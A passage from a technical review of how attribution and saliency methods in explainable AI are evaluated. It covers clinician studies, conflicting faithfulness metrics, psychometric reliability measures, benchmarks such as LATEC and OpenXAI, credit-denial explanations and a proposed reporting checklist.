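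The largest experiment with radiologists, however, suggests that better heatmaps may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* varied how much explanation accompanied correct and incorrect suggestions about mammograms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the experimenters designed the explanations by hand, so the results did not depend on how well an attribution method worked. Across 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical information reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

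In a study of 16 clinicians in the same review, accuracy also depended on the colours of the heatmaps and on which level of the network they came from. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the activation values that some models use to compare an image with training examples. That objection doesn't apply to HIVE's results for Grad-CAM, but it shows that trying to simplify an explanation can make it less useful.

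Participants also need enough knowledge to use what they see. A map that correctly marks a dog's muzzle is little help to someone who doesn't know how the muzzles of two breeds differ. Nguyen and colleagues tried to address this by testing 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were 68% accurate, and the six who used similar training images were 77% accurate. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and expertise in machine learning doesn't provide knowledge of dog breeds.

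Finally, a study may be too small to detect a modest benefit. In the fox experiment, each group gave about 630 test answers. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be more than 5 percentage points. The experiment can rule out a gain as large as the 20-point gain from Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves, but for several methods it cannot rule out a gain of a few points.

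## Whether the tests agree with one another

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of attribution methods. For example, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four methods to a small network that classifies film reviews, using the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". By sufficiency (how well the top words alone preserve the prediction), word omission, which is occlusion for single words, came first and LIME came last. LIME came first and word omission last when they measured what share of the words must be deleted, highest-scoring first, before the predicted class changes.

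The conflict may be partly due to how short the sentence is. Chan and colleagues average sufficiency over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. In a nine-word sentence, the three smallest shares keep at most one word each, so the score depends heavily on how the network classifies an empty or one-word review.

### Reliability measures from psychometrics

A psychological test is valid if it measures what its designers intend, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough, since a scale that always reads five kilograms too high is consistent and still wrong. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied these criteria to faithfulness metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They could not test validity because they had no correct saliency maps for a realistic network. They had built some for very simple models,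 but the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, each image is an examiner, and the metric marks the results. They used three measures of reliability:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the images that score well with one attribution method also score well with the others, using the same metric.
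- Internal consistency is high if different metrics give similar scores to the same maps.

They measured the last two with rank correlations, and inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Suppose a metric ranks method A above method B on 60% of 10,000 images. Two randomly chosen images then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, compared with 0.5 by chance, so $\alpha$ is only 0.04. A's lead over the whole set is far too large to be luck, but it says almost nothing about which method will score better on the next image. This matters to a doctor who has one scan and one map.

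In tests by Tomsett and colleagues, three faithfulness metrics did not appear to measure the same thing. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. Two of the metrics were versions of AOPC, one removing the highest-scoring pixels first and the other the lowest-scoring. The third was the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of altering that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours. The metrics' results varied widely between images, depended on details such as the replacement colour, and could be unreliable for individual maps.

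The last finding does not require either metric to be faulty. Add a weak third input to the "or" function:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$$

At $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.1. The two metrics then rank two attributions in opposite orders:

| Attribution | Correlation with single removals | AOPC |
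|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, (0, 0, 0.1) | 1 | 0.325 |
| Integrated Gradients, (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | −1 | 0.525 |

Inter-method reliability is also a doubtful goal. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts this measure, treats a high value as desirable because the model is the same whichever method explains it. But a metric that ignored the map and returned the network's confidence would have perfect inter-method reliability. AOPC may have the same problem to some degree, since some predictions collapse after a few pixels are altered, whatever the order.

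Tomsett and colleagues left out a fourth measure, test-retest reliability, because their network and attribution methods are deterministic. But one of their methods for replacing pixels uses random colours, and they estimated the correlation from 100 randomly chosen pixels out of 1,024. For a single image, a correlation near zero based on 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1. Repeating the measurements would have shown how much of the inconsistency was noise. Their study covers one network and one dataset, so it shows only that these metrics can be unreliable.

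### Telling real attributions from random ones

Chan and colleagues tested whether metrics can recognise a bad attribution. They define the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

We write $u \succ v$ when attribution $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ when the metric gives $u$ the better score. Estimating $D$ requires pairs in which one attribution is more faithful. They pair the output of a real method with scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and assume that the real one is almost always more faithful. They prove that if this assumption holds with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ for each pair, the resulting error in $D$ is below $\varepsilon$. They argue that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it.

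They tested six metrics on two collections of film reviews and one of news articles, using BERT and a convolutional network:

| Metrics | Result |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Highest diagnosticity, with few runs of the model |
| Two correlations between the scores and the output as words leave or enter the text | Promising diagnosticity, but slow |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class, and what share of the words one must delete to change it | Worst overall |

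Comprehensiveness takes six runs of the model for a text of any length, while the correlations take about one run per word. The top-word metric probably does badly because it can only return 0 or 1. If neither deletion changes the class, the real and random attributions tie, and a tie does not count as a success.

Random scores are easy to tell from real attributions, however. On film reviews, a metric that counted the adjectives among the top words would probably manage it without ever running the classifier. High diagnosticity therefore does not show that a metric can rank two real methods correctly. The test may also favour metrics that delete words, because two of the six variants that supplied the real attributions, LIME and word omission, also work by deleting words.

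Later results were less encouraging. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. Softer versions, which mask each word's representation in proportion to its score, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Random guessing would score 0.5, although ties could partly explain why three of the four averages are lower. Diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, and the metrics still ranked different methods best. On images, Cohen and colleagues similarly found that deletion often failed to separate real maps from random ones.

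A better test would use explanations whose faithfulness the experimenter controls. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for explanations written in ordinary language. It edits a model to control the reason behind an answer, then checks whether a metric gives a better score to the explanation that states that reason. Experimenters could test metrics for attributions in the same way, using the planted watermarks and words described earlier.

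### Small and large disturbances

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents another check, MetaQuantus. The experimenter disturbs the input or the network and recomputes the metric. A good metric should barely change after a small disturbance and change clearly after a large one. The check doesn't require knowing the correct attribution, so researchers can apply it to any metric.

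Passing the check is again better evidence that a metric is reliable than that it is valid. For example, a metric could measure the share of a map's scores that lies in the middle of the picture. Slight noise would hardly change this share, while random weights would probably scatter the scores and lower it. The metric could therefore pass both parts of the check while measuring only whether the scores fall where photographers usually put their subjects.

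For example, the two revised randomisation tests described earlier did best on this kind of check, although both make it harder to detect that Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers.

### Larger comparisons

A ranking of methods that held across many metrics, networks and datasets would be more convincing than any single result. The largest attempt to test for one is LATEC, the benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to several network architectures and to photographs, 3D point clouds and 3D volumes, for a total of 7,560 combinations. The paper also lists gaps and inconsistencies among 18 earlier studies, examines how the methods rank under different metrics, and proposes a more robust way to evaluate attribution methods.

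Including more networks in a benchmark reduces the risk that a ranking depends on one unusual network, but it does not show whether the metrics measure the right things. If 12 of 20 metrics rewarded compact maps, an average over all 20 would favour methods that produce compact maps, however many networks the benchmark included.

OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, shows how much a small difference in definition can matter. *Unifying VXAI* counts 11 metrics in it, covering faithfulness and stability. One of them, PGI, adds random noise to the highest-ranked features and measures how much the predicted probability changes in either direction, whereas comprehensiveness counts only a fall as a success. If altering the top feature raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, PGI counts the 0.3 change in the attribution's favour, while a signed measure counts it against.

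*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for uncertainty attribution, which score each feature's contribution to a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. It applies eight metrics to handwritten digits and wine data. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently from one sample to the next, but agreement between methods was low. Gradient-based methods reliably beat perturbation-based ones on two properties, one of which was consistency, meaning that repeated runs give the same scores. Methods that draw random samples are naturally weaker on this property.

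Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough. Their metrics cover different properties, including faithfulness, stability and simplicity, which supports this conclusion better than the low agreement does. There is no reason to expect a simple map to be faithful. Researchers can compute several metrics with Quantus, a toolkit that has over 30 of them.

### Disagreement as measurement error

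If all faithfulness metrics are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, then better measurement should bring them together. Psychometrics has a formula for how much noise lowers the correlation between two measurements:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities. Suppose two metrics would correlate at 0.8 without noise, and each has a reliability of 0.5. Their observed correlation would be only 0.4. A low correlation between metrics is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things unless someone has also measured the noise in each.

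Noise is easier to fix than bias, because researchers can use more samples, repeat the measurement with new random seeds and report the spread. Adding more images with grey patches does not correct the bias caused by how unusual those images are. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

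### Metrics that define faithfulness differently

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurement. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form with three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the metric runs the model. The assessment rule determines which responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation turns the assessments into one number. Here are five of the eight:

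| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Subtract a random perturbation from the input | Squared error in the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of features | Fall in output, paired with the group's total score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected features | Fall in output | Mean |
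| AOPC | Remove the top features step by step | Fall in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected features | Fall in output, with a minus sign | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make, so a researcher who finds that they conflict can look for the cause there. The rewritten version of each metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

Shanklin and colleagues then prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict with one another. Their example has four features, each either present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The outputs for the relevant pairs are:

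| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

They compare three attributions. Infidelity uses single removals, and the other two metrics use the two highest-scoring features:

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
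| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The top attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only features 1 and 2 lowers the output from 20 to 1, which gives it the worst sufficiency of the three. Adding a feature never lowers the output in this example, so the conflict between metrics does not depend on a strangely behaved model. It does not come from random measurement error either, because the example involves no sampling or noise.

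They conclude from this that "accurately reflects the model" is an incomplete requirement. An attribution that ranks income first could mean that the decision depends on income, that income alone would be enough for the decision, or that changing income would move the output by a certain amount. Each claim calls for a different metric, so someone has to decide which claim is intended before choosing a metric.

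The argument is strong for the metrics it covers, but the framework includes only those that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight metrics as incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues say that the eight share one standard of accuracy, but this is partly a result of how they selected the metrics. The framework also excludes ROAR because it retrains the model.

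The proof also shows only that definitions can conflict, not how often such conflicts cause the disagreements seen in practice. Most experiments mix conflicts of definition with measurement error. When Tomsett and colleagues changed the replacement colour, for example, they changed both the comparisons and how unusual the images looked. If nobody cares specifically about grey pixels, the effect of choosing grey over random colours is best treated as measurement error. For a loan applicant, however, the choice of reference is part of what the explanation means. It therefore makes sense to settle the definition before checking whether the metric measures it reliably.

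### Choosing a metric for credit-denial notices

One setting in which to test this advice is American lending, where the law requires that a lender's reasons for refusing credit "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of the approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history, then names the factors with the largest shares.

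Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation, and they examine two of its choices. The setting gives fairly clear guidance on the reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an official example compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score, so a reference near the approval threshold suits the purpose better than one well above it. The procedure allows such a reference, but Shanklin and colleagues' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

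The setting gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries:

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
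|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Correcting either of the first two factors would help this applicant more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking by single corrections has the opposite problem. When both factors are bad and either alone triggers the penalty, as in the "or" function, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any credit. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle this choice, the assessment rule or the aggregation. Their argument supports a particular kind of reference applicant but does not provide a complete metric that a lender or auditor could adopt.

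### What a study should report

If scores depend on so many choices, readers need to know what the choices were. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard:

1. The model, its training and the output that the attribution explains
2. What counts as a feature, and any processing before display, such as taking absolute values
3. The baseline
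4. How the method represents absent features
5. The path or the sampling strategy
6. The axioms that the method satisfies
7. The number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. The result of at least one randomisation test
9. At least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability
10. The known failures that could apply

Items 2 and 3 would change how one reads some of the earlier results. Under item 2, Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test with signed scores but looks much worse with absolute values. Item 2 is also why one cannot directly compare the agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on image segments with the agreement between gradient methods on pixels. Item 3 matters for the coloured-shapes benchmark, where Integrated Gradients' score depended heavily on the baseline's colour.

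In the study of GPT-2's features, the attributions did not seem to predict the direction of an effect. Item 7 would have helped, because repeating the calculation with other background sentences could have shown whether the signs of the average scores were mostly due to chance.

However, the checklist does not include the conservation rule, which Sarpong and Commey count among their five choices. Researchers could complete the list without stating whether they used LRP's epsilon rule or its z-plus rule, which differ greatly in how well their maps reflect the class being explained. Item 8 might reveal the problem, but only if the researchers randomised the upper layers.

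Item 9 is also too loose. In one of the survey's worked examples, a study of an image classifier reports an insertion score of 0.74. The example does not give the starting image for the insertion test, the number of pixels restored at each step or the score for a random order, so readers cannot properly compare the result with the 0.727 that RISE achieved in its original test. Another example reports that the attributions for a set of decision trees passed a test with "random weights". Decision trees have split points and leaf values instead of weights, so readers would still need to know what the study randomised.
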